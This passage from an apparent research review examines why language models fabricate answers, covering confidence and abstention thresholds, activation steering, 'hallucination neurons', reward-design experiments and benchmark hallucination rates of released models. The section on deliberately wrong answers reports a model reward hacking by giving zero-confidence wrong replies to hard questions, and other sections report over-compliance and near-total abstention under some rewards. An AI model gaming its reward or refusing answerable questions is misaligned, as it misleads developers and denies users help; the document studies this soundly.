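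GPT-4o was too cautious in the fourth phase. On questions where its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time when the stated threshold was only about 46%. By the same fitted rule, a stated threshold of 80% had the same effect as one of about 99%. The other models weighted their confidence differently, and only DeepSeek's model gave confidence and the threshold roughly equal weight. This phase is good evidence for the two-step model because the researchers changed the threshold themselves and had measured confidence beforehand. Moon's smaller models had barely responded to changes in the threshold.

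After the first phase, the researchers also showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities did. Yet in all four models, the ratings helped to predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for the probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues see this as a sign that models evaluate their answers in a partly separate process. If so, that process influences abstention even though it is a less accurate guide than the probabilities.

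The experiment also left out Llama 3.1 70B, which abstained by choosing the fifth option on only 4% of questions in the second phase, too few to analyse. The conclusion that confidence drives abstention therefore applies to models that already abstain fairly often, although the models that most need explaining are those that almost never abstain.

Gemma, too, needed a different prompt in the fourth phase, because it rarely abstained with GPT-4o's. Of 20 paraphrases, the researchers kept the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. This choice doesn't affect the steering experiment, which used the prompt from the second phase.

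### What steering Gemma changed

To find a direction for steering, Kumaran and colleagues used questions that Gemma had answered correctly in the second phase. For each question, they subtracted the probability of the abstention option from the probability of the best answer. They compared the activations on 25 questions with a large gap and 25 with a small one. Adding the resulting direction should increase Gemma's confidence, and subtracting it should reduce it. The strongest additions were 6% of the size of the activations, far smaller than those in Ferrando and colleagues' experiment.

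Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of 500 new questions. Abstention rose to 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and fell to 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. The published accuracy figures can be used to calculate how many right and wrong answers Gemma gave in each condition.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards high confidence | 49.9% | 43.1% | 7.0% |
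| Pushed towards low confidence | 19.8% | 13.7% | 66.5% |

The large swing from such small additions shows that the direction affects Gemma's choice to answer. But moving from high to low confidence removed about 60% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones. If the threshold had been low and the confidence reliable, most of the right answers should have remained. Gemma's confidence from the first phase had an AUROC of 0.62, and a probe of its activations just before the answer did no better, at 0.59. On these questions, Gemma resembles the hypothetical Model B, whose confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right.

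Kumaran and colleagues also tried to determine which of the two steps the steering had changed, using mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides an effect among its possible routes. They attributed 67.1% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26.2% to changes in policy, meaning how likely Gemma was to abstain at a given level of confidence. They conclude that steering worked mainly on the first step and left the second largely unchanged.

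The confidence measure undermines this conclusion. It was the change in the probability of the best answer minus the change in the probability of abstaining. Gemma always gave its most probable reply, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than the best answer. Any intervention that turned an answer into an abstention therefore had to lower the measure, whichever step it acted on.

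For example, suppose Gemma gives its best answer a probability of 40% and abstention 25%. An intervention makes it more likely to abstain without changing how it ranks the four answers. Abstention rises to 46%, and the best answer falls to 29% because the probabilities must add up to 100%. The analysis adds the 11-point fall to the 21-point rise and records a 32-point loss of confidence, even though only Gemma's tendency to abstain has changed.

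The steering direction has the same problem, because the researchers chose the questions for it by the gap between answering and abstaining. Abstention had an average probability of 27% in the group with the small gap, compared with 12% in the other group. The direction may therefore reflect a readiness to abstain as well as doubt about the answer. The researchers took the direction from the second phase because a steering direction usually works best in the setting it comes from. A cleaner test would take it from the first phase, when abstaining was impossible. If that direction still changed abstention in the second phase, the case that confidence plays a role would be much stronger.

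The large change in abstention is sound evidence that Gemma's internal state controls whether it abstains, but the split into 67% and 26% can't show whether C or T changed.

### Neurons linked to compliance

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) linked fabrication to a wider tendency to go along with the user by studying single neurons, the model's basic computing units. For each of six open models, they collected 1,000 trivia questions that the model answered correctly ten times out of ten and 1,000 that it answered wrongly every time without abstaining. They measured how much each neuron contributed while the model wrote its answer, then trained a classifier to separate correct from wrong answers using only a few neurons. Of the neurons the classifier used, they called those more active during wrong answers "H-neurons", with H for hallucination. These made up less than 0.1% of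 the neurons in each model.

These few neurons could detect many fabrications. In Llama 3.3 70B, they distinguished right from wrong answers to new trivia questions with 82.7% accuracy, compared with 68.4% for the same number of random neurons. For questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine, the accuracies were 96.7% and 69.6%. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was an exception. Its selected neurons were only 43.1% accurate on questions about invented things, worse than random neurons.

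The researchers then multiplied the activity of the H-neurons by factors from 0 to 3 and tested how often the models accepted a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), followed misleading text in the prompt, gave up a right answer when the user doubted it, or complied with a harmful request. Compliance generally rose as the neurons became more active, although in some models it temporarily fell. Gao and colleagues call this tendency over-compliance, and regard fabricating an answer as another way of giving users what they seem to want.

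Gao and colleagues trace over-compliance to pretraining. The classifiers also worked on the base versions of the models, and assistant training had changed the H-neurons' parameters less than those of most other neurons. They argue that the next-word objective rewards fluent continuations whether or not they are true, and cite Kalai and colleagues' theory in support. Their work therefore favours the incentive explanation, in the version that attributes fabrication more to pretraining than to benchmark scores or human feedback. In the two-step model, over-compliance would be a low T.

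The evidence for this interpretation is incomplete. Finding the neurons in base models shows that they arose during pretraining, but not that the next-word objective created a drive to comply. The selection method compared facts the models had with facts they lacked, so it would also pick out neurons that respond to failed recall. Amplifying the neurons made the models more compliant, which suggests that they aren't a pure signal of doubt, since more doubt should have made the models more careful. But tripling a neuron's activity may also damage a model's ability to notice a false premise or defend a right answer. None of the four tests measured whether a model abstained on ordinary factual questions that it couldn't answer.

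Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated parts of the work using Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of the same model. For Gemma, detection again worked on trivia (AUROC 0.81) and biomedical questions (0.97), but less well on questions from web searches (0.63). The particular neurons seem to matter less than the term "hallucination neurons" implies. Of the 22 neurons the method selected in Gemma, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons it did not select, and repeating the selection on resampled data gave only partly overlapping sets. No neuron appeared in the sets for all three kinds of question.

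The interventions had small effects. Switching off the H-neurons in Gemma lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Cavus and colleagues take the drop as support for a causal role, but acknowledge that a general loss of ability could explain it. The scoring also counted refusals as wrong, so if switching off the neurons made the model less eager to answer, as Gao and colleagues' account predicts, some of the drop could come from new refusals. Gao and colleagues concede that simply turning the neurons up or down is not enough to control fabrication while keeping a model useful.

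## Training models with different rewards and data

The most direct test of the incentive explanation is to train copies of the same model, changing only the reward. If that explanation is right, a copy that loses points for wrong answers should give far fewer of them and keep most of its right ones. Several groups have run such experiments since 2025, mostly on open models with fewer than ten billion parameters.

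### How a reward acts on abstention

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly. The table shows what it earns on average under two scoring rules.

| | Right 1, abstain 0, wrong 0 | Right 1, abstain 0, wrong −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing is better than abstaining, as Kalai and colleagues proved for right-or-wrong grading in general. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering is better only if the chance of being right is above 50%.

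These averages shape the model over many trials, without the model calculating them. In a common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several replies to the same question and a grader scores them. The algorithm then makes replies that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

A group of ten replies might contain one right answer, four wrong answers and five abstentions. If a right answer earns 1 and every other reply earns 0, the average reward is 0.1. The right answer is 0.9 above that average and each other reply is 0.1 below it. Together, the five answers are 0.5 above average and the five abstentions are 0.5 below, so the model becomes more likely to answer. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the average drops to −0.3. Each abstention is then 0.3 above average and each wrong answer is 0.7 below, so the model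 becomes more likely to abstain.

### Abstention lost under right-or-wrong rewards

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, rewarding only right answers. In every prompt, they told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Before and after training, they tested the models on questions that have no answer. Refusals fell in all four models, in some cases by more than 80%. After training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused none of the unanswerable word problems and 1% of the unanswerable factual questions.

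They then repeated the training after replacing 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions, for which only a refusal earned the reward. One version left out that a list of consecutive numbers starts at 1. An ordinarily trained model assumed the list had 18 numbers and gave an answer, while a model trained on the mixed data said it didn't know. After training on the mixed data, Llama refused 79% of the unanswerable word problems and 70% of the unanswerable factual questions, although all the training problems were mathematical. Accuracy on answerable problems mostly fell by five percentage points or less. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still refused only 4% of the unanswerable word problems.

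The first result is good evidence that a right-or-wrong reward can make a model stop abstaining. The second is less relevant to fabrication than it looks, because its factual questions were ones that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. A model can learn to recognize such questions and still invent a stranger's birthday. On answerable problems, Shi and colleagues gave zero reward for both refusals and wrong answers, so guessing still earned more on average than refusing.

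Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, found a similar loss in a wider range of models. They tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including ones with false premises, missing details or outdated information. Training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects on which developers train such models. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) adds that reasoning models can represent internally that a problem is unsolvable without using that signal to abstain.

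### The same training with a penalty for errors

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) came closest to changing only the reward. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions. One version of each model received +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention, which creates the same incentive as giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The other version received +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

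The models in the table had no documents to consult, so they had to rely on recall. The results are averages over CRAG and three question sets not used in training.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before this training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama, penalty for errors | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen, before this training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
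| Qwen, right-or-wrong reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen, penalty for errors | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the penalty removed 68% of Llama's wrong answers but only 16% of its right ones. It removed 82% of Qwen's wrong answers and 35% of its right ones. The abstentions were therefore selective, as the incentive explanation predicts for a model with useful confidence and a low threshold, but far from perfect. If we assume that each penalized model would otherwise have answered like its right-or-wrong counterpart, its choices to answer or abstain, treated as a yes-or-no signal, separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.76 for Llama and 0.73 for Qwen. These values are close to the figure for GPT-5-mini's unprompted choices on SimpleQA.

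Wei and colleagues conclude that their method made the models better at recognizing the limits of their knowledge. However, they didn't measure discrimination before and after training, and another result suggests that some of the information was present before training. When they sampled many answers from the untrained Llama and took the most common one, errors fell and abstentions rose. Right-or-wrong training largely removed this benefit.

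They also varied the reward for abstaining, this time giving Llama documents to consult. If a right answer earns +1, a wrong one −1 and abstaining r, answering has the higher expected reward when the model's confidence is above (1 + r)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Best threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
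| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed about seven wrong answers for every right one lost. Raising it again, to 0.5, removed more right answers than wrong ones. This trade-off resembles the one Koriat and Goldsmith found in people, and is what we would expect if the reward mainly changes the threshold for answering and leaves discrimination about the same.

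The training carried over to school mathematics, where Llama's errors fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and its accuracy rose slightly. An older method did much worse there. It fine-tunes the model to say "I don't know" to questions it never answered correctly in 256 attempts. Llama had been solving 83% of the mathematics problems, but imitating refusals taught it to decline 91% of them, with little regard to whether it could solve them.

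### When the reward produces too much abstention

A small reward for abstaining can also make a model stop answering. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports that a model trained to answer questions with a search engine refused 99.9% of the time when the reward for refusing was 0.05.

The way GRPO scales rewards may explain such collapses. The usual version subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. Suppose half the replies in a group are abstentions worth 0.05 and half are wrong answers worth 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.025, so the abstentions score +1 and the wrong answers score −1, the same as if an abstention had earned a full point. *KARL* (2026) finds that groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions dominate what a model learns about abstaining.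 Every such group makes the model more likely to abstain, however small the reward for abstaining. Once the model always abstains, all its replies earn the same reward and it stops learning.

Models differ in how selectively they abstain when the reward for abstaining rises. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied this reward on multiple-choice medical questions. For Granite-3.3-2B, an IBM model, raising the reward from −0.5 to −0.25 increased abstentions from 0% to 7%. Right answers fell from 49.1% to 46.4% and wrong ones from 50.8% to 46.4%, so its remaining answers were hardly more reliable. At a reward of 0.3, it abstained on everything. Like the hypothetical Model B, Granite seems to have had little information about which answers to withhold. Qwen3-4B did better. At a reward of 0.3, it abstained on 41% of the questions, and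 its errors had fallen from 32.5% to 10.3%.

The same rewards failed on open-ended questions because the models almost never said "I don't know." Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that a model already sometimes produces. A model might therefore keep fabricating under a good reward, even with excellent confidence, because it never tries the alternative.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

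A penalty for errors acts on the decision to answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead rewarded a model for stating its confidence accurately. In their method, called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. It then earns

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade predictions.

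On the question with a 20% chance of success, a model that reports 90% confidence receives an average reward of −0.45, while one that reports 20% receives 0.04. In general, a model that reports its true chance p of being right receives p² on average, so choosing the answer most likely to be right also increases its average reward.

They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, which come with paragraphs to read, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer. They also tested it on six other question sets, including SimpleQA and school mathematics.

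| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.68 |

Discrimination clearly improved here, and moving a threshold can't by itself raise AUROC. On HotpotQA, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 37 percentage points with the right-or-wrong reward and 3 with RLCR. On the other datasets, the gap was still 21 points with RLCR.

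But a model that states its confidence badly may still have better internal information about whether its answer is right. In the right-or-wrong model, the probability of the words in the answer had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, slightly above RLCR's 0.69. For those questions, the new reward may only have taught the model to report information it already had. On the other sets, the same probability and the best separately trained classifier both reached only 0.60, so RLCR may have improved the information as well. Damani and colleagues didn't let the model abstain, so reducing errors would still require someone to choose a confidence threshold below which the model withholds its answer.

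Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, arrived at the same reward by averaging over all the thresholds a user might choose. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct only on mathematics. On 100 very hard competition problems, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.72 to 0.90, and its accuracy rose from 29% to 40%. Training with a right-or-wrong reward also raised the AUROC, to 0.79, so such a reward doesn't always make a model's confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

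The result on SimpleQA's factual questions is more important for fabrication. The AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70 while accuracy stayed at about 6%. The model had learned no new facts, but its confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Wu and colleagues take this as proof that calibration is a skill separate from knowledge. However, they didn't compare the model's stated confidence with a probe or with its word probabilities on these questions, so training on mathematics may only have taught it to state doubts it already had.

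They also trained a critic alongside a model with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward. A critic is a second network that some training methods use to predict how much reward the model will receive. Its predictions had an AUROC of 0.88 on the hard mathematics problems, well above the 0.79 for the model's own stated confidence. Training with a reward for right answers alone can therefore produce good estimates of whether those answers are correct, but these estimates come from the critic, which developers normally discard after training.

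### Deliberately wrong answers

Small changes to a confidence reward can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest attempt. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested a version that doubles the squared term. On the question with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt then scores −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 scores 0. The deliberately wrong answer scores higher on average whenever an honest attempt has less than a 50% chance of being right.

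Trained this way, Qwen2.5-3B gave replies such as "Unknown" with zero confidence. On a HotpotQA set with some paragraphs removed, its accuracy was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% under a right-or-wrong reward. Tan and colleagues call this reward hacking and conclude that the model selected the harder questions to get wrong. The results also suggest that the model had some idea of which questions were hard, since it lost a much larger share of its right answers on those. On a set of advanced mathematics problems, it gave up almost completely.

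They also compared eight reward schemes that don't have this flaw. The right-or-wrong reward produced the most overconfident models, and schemes that penalize overconfidence more heavily generally lowered stated confidence. By choosing a reward, developers can therefore shift a model's confidence as well as its threshold.

### One model for many thresholds

A fixed penalty trains a model for only one confidence threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each penalty and argued that a single model lacked the capacity to serve every level of risk. Wu and colleagues first tried to train one model for all thresholds. They stated a random threshold t in each prompt, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The model's abstentions hardly varied with t, and it abstained too often even when t was 0.

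In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to GRPO. Most groups of replies contain only one or two different rewards. When there are two, dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the penalty's size, so errors are penalized equally whether the prompt demanded 10% or 90% confidence. Without the division, the penalty's size matters again, but it grows without limit as the confidence threshold t approaches 1 and makes training unstable. They therefore dropped the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds during training. This scaling doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining, because it multiplies all the rewards at a given threshold by the same positive number.

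With this fix, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained on about 19% of questions when the stated threshold was 10% and about 49% when it was 90%, averaged over eight tests. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81% over the same range. When told to answer every question, it was about as accurate as a model trained with a right-or-wrong reward. On competition mathematics, the number of wrong answers fell much faster than the number of right ones as the threshold rose.

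On SimpleQA Verified, training helped much less. A larger, 30-billion-parameter version answered fewer questions, so it lost less than half as many points as the right-or-wrong model when errors carried a penalty. But its answers were still mostly wrong. Their accuracy was on average about 37 percentage points below the stated thresholds, almost the same gap as for the right-or-wrong model. For this model and these facts, the reward changed T but left C nearly as uninformative as before. He and colleagues attribute errors on such questions to missing knowledge, which leaves few right answers to separate from the wrong ones.

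### Learning new facts

Developers often fine-tune models without a reward, by training them to imitate correct answers. Every example contains an answer, whether or not the model knew it beforehand. In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found that teaching models unfamiliar facts this way made them give wrong answers to questions they had previously answered correctly. Kang and colleagues concluded that the unfamiliar examples in fine-tuning data influence how a model fabricates. One proposed explanation is that the model learns a habit of answering beyond its knowledge, which would be an incentive effect in a broad sense.

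Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They fine-tuned models on 8,000 facts the models already knew and 8,000 they didn't, then tested them on other facts they had known before fine-tuning. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on these other facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unfamiliar ones. Accuracy didn't fall like this when the training data contained only familiar facts.

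Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of invented places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with random codes. Training on a million realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on a million codes lowered it by no more than 4. If a habit of answering were the cause, the names and the codes should have done similar damage. In a smaller experiment, the damage shrank at each step as they made the realistic names less like real ones. They conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names. Training the model to keep its output close to that of an earlier copy of itself reduced the 15-point loss to about 2 points.

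This is strong evidence that a habit of answering does not explain the lost facts. It is weaker evidence about fabrication in general, because Kaplan and colleagues counted errors only on questions that the model used to get right. A habit of answering would matter most on questions whose answers the model never learned, where the alternative to an error is to abstain.

### Training knowledge and judgement separately

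Fu and colleagues measured how learning facts affects monitoring. They asked seven models whether they could answer each question correctly, then compared the probability of "yes" with whether the model did answer correctly. They then trained one copy of each model on facts and another on judging whether it could answer.

| | Change in accuracy after learning facts | AUROC before | AUROC after learning facts | AUROC after training judgement |
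|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +2 points | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.732 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +6 | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +12 | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7 | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.812 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +6 | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.792 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +4 | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.829 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2 | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.717 |

Learning new facts usually damaged monitoring only slightly. AUROC fell by 0.22 in the three-billion-parameter model, but the other five falls were between 0.016 and 0.042. Training the judgement helped most in models whose judgement had been close to chance. It also cut the smallest model's accuracy from 20% to 6%, but the other models lost no accuracy. When the researchers trained the facts first and the judgement afterwards, all seven models kept nearly all their new knowledge and ended with a higher AUROC than they started with.

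To find where the judgement arises, Fu and colleagues scrambled the model's representation of a question's subject, then restored the original activations one layer at a time. The yes-or-no judgement recovered most when they restored layers about two-thirds of the way through the model. Earlier research with the same technique had located stored facts about one-third of the way through. Training on facts changed the early and middle layers more, while training on judgement mostly changed the late ones. These findings are consistent with a check on what the model has recalled, but they don't prove it has a dedicated monitoring system, since a model may compute any yes-or-no reply in its later layers.

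The researchers used the separation to design a method that adds two small sets of parameters to the model, one for knowledge and one for judgement. To train the knowledge parameters, they have the model answer in its own words, and then they correct only the mistaken part. If it attributes *Pride and Prejudice* to Charlotte Brontë, they change the name to Jane Austen and train on that name alone. They save copies of the model as it learns and then train the judgement parameters on all the copies, so that the right reply to "Can you answer this question correctly?" changes from no to yes when the model learns the fact. A final stage of reinforcement learning rewards accurate judgements followed by either a right answer or a valid explanation for not answering.

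They tried this on Qwen2.5-7B with 5,000 trivia questions and tested it on 1,000 others.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | Wrongly judged it could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.2% | 0.688 | 68.3% |
| After learning facts | 67.9% | 0.603 | 60.1% |
| After training judgement | 69.9% | 0.770 | 47.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 69.2% | 0.809 | 43.2% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong. Even at the end, it classed 43% of them as ones it could answer. An existing method for eliciting confidence reached an AUROC of 0.810 on the original model, so the two-channel method is more useful for preserving good judgement through an update than for improving on earlier methods. The judgement also needs retraining as the model learns new facts. When it was trained only in the first round, its AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.754 after two further rounds of new facts,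 while retraining in each round kept it near 0.80.

The incentive explanation could account for greater overconfidence after fact training, because the training examples never include an abstention and so might make a model more likely to say "yes". It would not account for a lower AUROC, which depends only on how the model ranks questions. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 5,000 questions reduced the AUROC on the other questions to 0.519. It also reduced accuracy on them from 67.2% to 54.6%, so in that case the training had damaged the model's knowledge as well as its judgement.

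### Whether a cure by reward shows the cause

A new reward can reduce fabrication even if no earlier reward caused it, just as glasses correct poor eyesight whatever its cause. RLCR and the last stage of Fu and colleagues' method both raised AUROC, so they would have helped even if the models had fabricated because they couldn't judge their answers.

The results in the opposite direction are better evidence about causes. When Shi and colleagues and Wei and colleagues added a right-or-wrong reward, their models stopped abstaining, so the reward did cause some of the fabrication in those models, but not most of it. Without documents, Wei and colleagues' Llama answered 53% of questions wrongly before the right-or-wrong training and ten percentage points more afterward. Earlier rewards may have contributed to the 53%, since the developers had already trained the model as an assistant, but the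 experiment can't show how much.

A reward that fails is also inconclusive. Wu and colleagues' model ignored stated thresholds, which they attributed to the difficulty of learning a strategy that was consistent across all of them. A similar model later followed thresholds after He and colleagues changed how the algorithm processed the rewards. The first failure is therefore weak evidence that the model lacked usable confidence.

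None of these reward experiments measured a model's internal confidence before training and then checked whether the model began abstaining on the questions where that confidence had been lowest. The closest evidence is still Ferrando and colleagues' finding that Gemma's refusals depend on a feature that existed before Google trained the model to refuse.

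## Fabrication in released models

Outsiders can retrain small open models, but with the best commercial models they can only ask questions and count the errors. The results vary widely between developers. When OpenAI's top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, doesn't answer a hard factual question correctly, it gives a wrong answer 59% of the time. Google's Gemini 4 Argon does so 4% of the time, because it nearly always says that it doesn't know.

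### How the rate works

Both figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test run by the firm Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software, each with a short, exact answer. The models have no search engine and must rely on recall. The prompt tells them to be clear when they don't know an answer, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Another language model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The "hallucination rate" is then

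incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate differs from the share of a model's answers that are wrong. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a rate of 20/40, or 50%, although only a quarter of its answers are wrong. If it learns the answers to ten of the questions it used to decline, its rate rises to 20/30, or 67%, even though it makes no new errors.

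The firm also publishes accuracy, the share of all questions a model gets right, and a net score that subtracts the percentage wrong from the percentage right. The net score applies an error penalty of 1.

### Knowledge and restraint

The table shows four models' results on the current version of the test, which has 3,000 questions. Most of the figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the results page for its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 and the rate for Claude Fable 5.2 are calculated from their net scores, and all figures are rounded.

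| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

Among these four, the models that know more have higher rates. This is partly because of how the rate is calculated, since Fable 5.2 has a higher rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers. GPT-6.2 Astra also fits the pattern. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks it second in accuracy, behind Fable 5.2.

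Other models don't fit this pattern. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the current test, at 8%. On the earlier version, Artificial Analysis recorded a rate of 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, another very small model. A model can easily achieve a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models were more accurate but did not consistently have lower rates. How much a model knows and how often it declines when it doesn't know the answer therefore seem to vary separately.

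Which model scores best depends on the penalty for an error. Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, but with a penalty of 9, it and Opus 5.5 would both score below zero, while Carbon would score about 0.16 points per question and Argon about 0.29. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models on different questions, and all four lost more than a point per question at that penalty.

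### What a rate shows about monitoring

Two models can have identical published figures for different reasons. Suppose Models D and E each get 50 of 100 questions right, get 25 wrong and decline 25, so both have a rate of 50%. Model D has little confidence in 22 of its wrong answers and 2 of its right ones, but gives them anyway because its threshold for answering is so low. Model E is highly confident in all 75 of its answers. The table shows what happens if both answer only when they are more than 50% confident.

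| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either model, as tested | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Model D, 50% threshold | 48 | 3 | 49 | 6% |
| Model E, 50% threshold | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% |

A high rate could therefore result from either a low threshold or poor monitoring. A low rate is more informative if the model also answers many questions correctly. Nobody has published how many of the declined questions Argon would have got right. If it knew as much as Fable 5.2, it could have got 79% of all the questions right, and it would have given 61% of its potential right answers and 10% of its potential wrong ones. Its choices to answer or decline, treated as a yes-or-no signal, would then have an AUROC of about 0.75. If Argon knows less than Fable 5.2, it gave up fewer right answers and the AUROC is higher.

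Argon must therefore have a fairly good signal of which answers to withhold, and must use it. By the same reasoning, Fable 5.2's choices about when to answer have an AUROC of at most about 0.71, even if it would have got every question it declined wrong. This limit applies only to its behavior, and its internal confidence could be a much better signal of which answers are right.

### Changes between versions

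Google's models came to give far fewer wrong answers within a year. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro led the original test in November 2025 with a net score of 13 and an accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's 39%. These figures imply that it got 53% of the questions right and 40% wrong, so it gave a wrong answer to about 85% of the questions it didn't get right. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that by September 2026, Argon got 50% right and gave a wrong answer to 15% of the rest, or about 8% of all questions.

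Wrong answers had fallen by about four-fifths, and right answers by only three percentage points. The incentive explanation predicts this kind of selective change from a better reward. But the later model may also have learned more, which would hide some of the right answers lost to caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, released between the two, had reached 55%. The scores can't show whether Google changed the reward, the training data or something else.

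OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Since GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was 63%, wrong answers must have fallen from about 38% of all questions to 19%. A higher threshold for answering can only remove answers, so it can't explain the rise in accuracy, and GPT-6 Astra must also have known or recalled more. On the current test, GPT-6 Astra's rate is 50% and GPT-6.2 Astra's is 59%. The newer model does not necessarily fabricate more, because its rate would also rise if it had learned the answers to questions that GPT-6 Astra declined.

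OpenAI also reported a lower hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it revised the figures after publishing them. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra announcement and found that, on launch day, OpenAI changed Astra's rate from 4.2% to 2% and Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%. The company told Fortune that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of performance. It later made another revision. OpenAI's rates are so far below those of Artificial Analysis that the two must measure different things.

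The measured rate also depends on the choice of questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and revised those that were ambiguous or mistaken. Argon's rate dropped from 15% to 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 51% to 50%. Faulty questions are a likely reason for the difference, because mistakes in the answer key can make up a large share of the apparent errors of a model that seldom fabricates.

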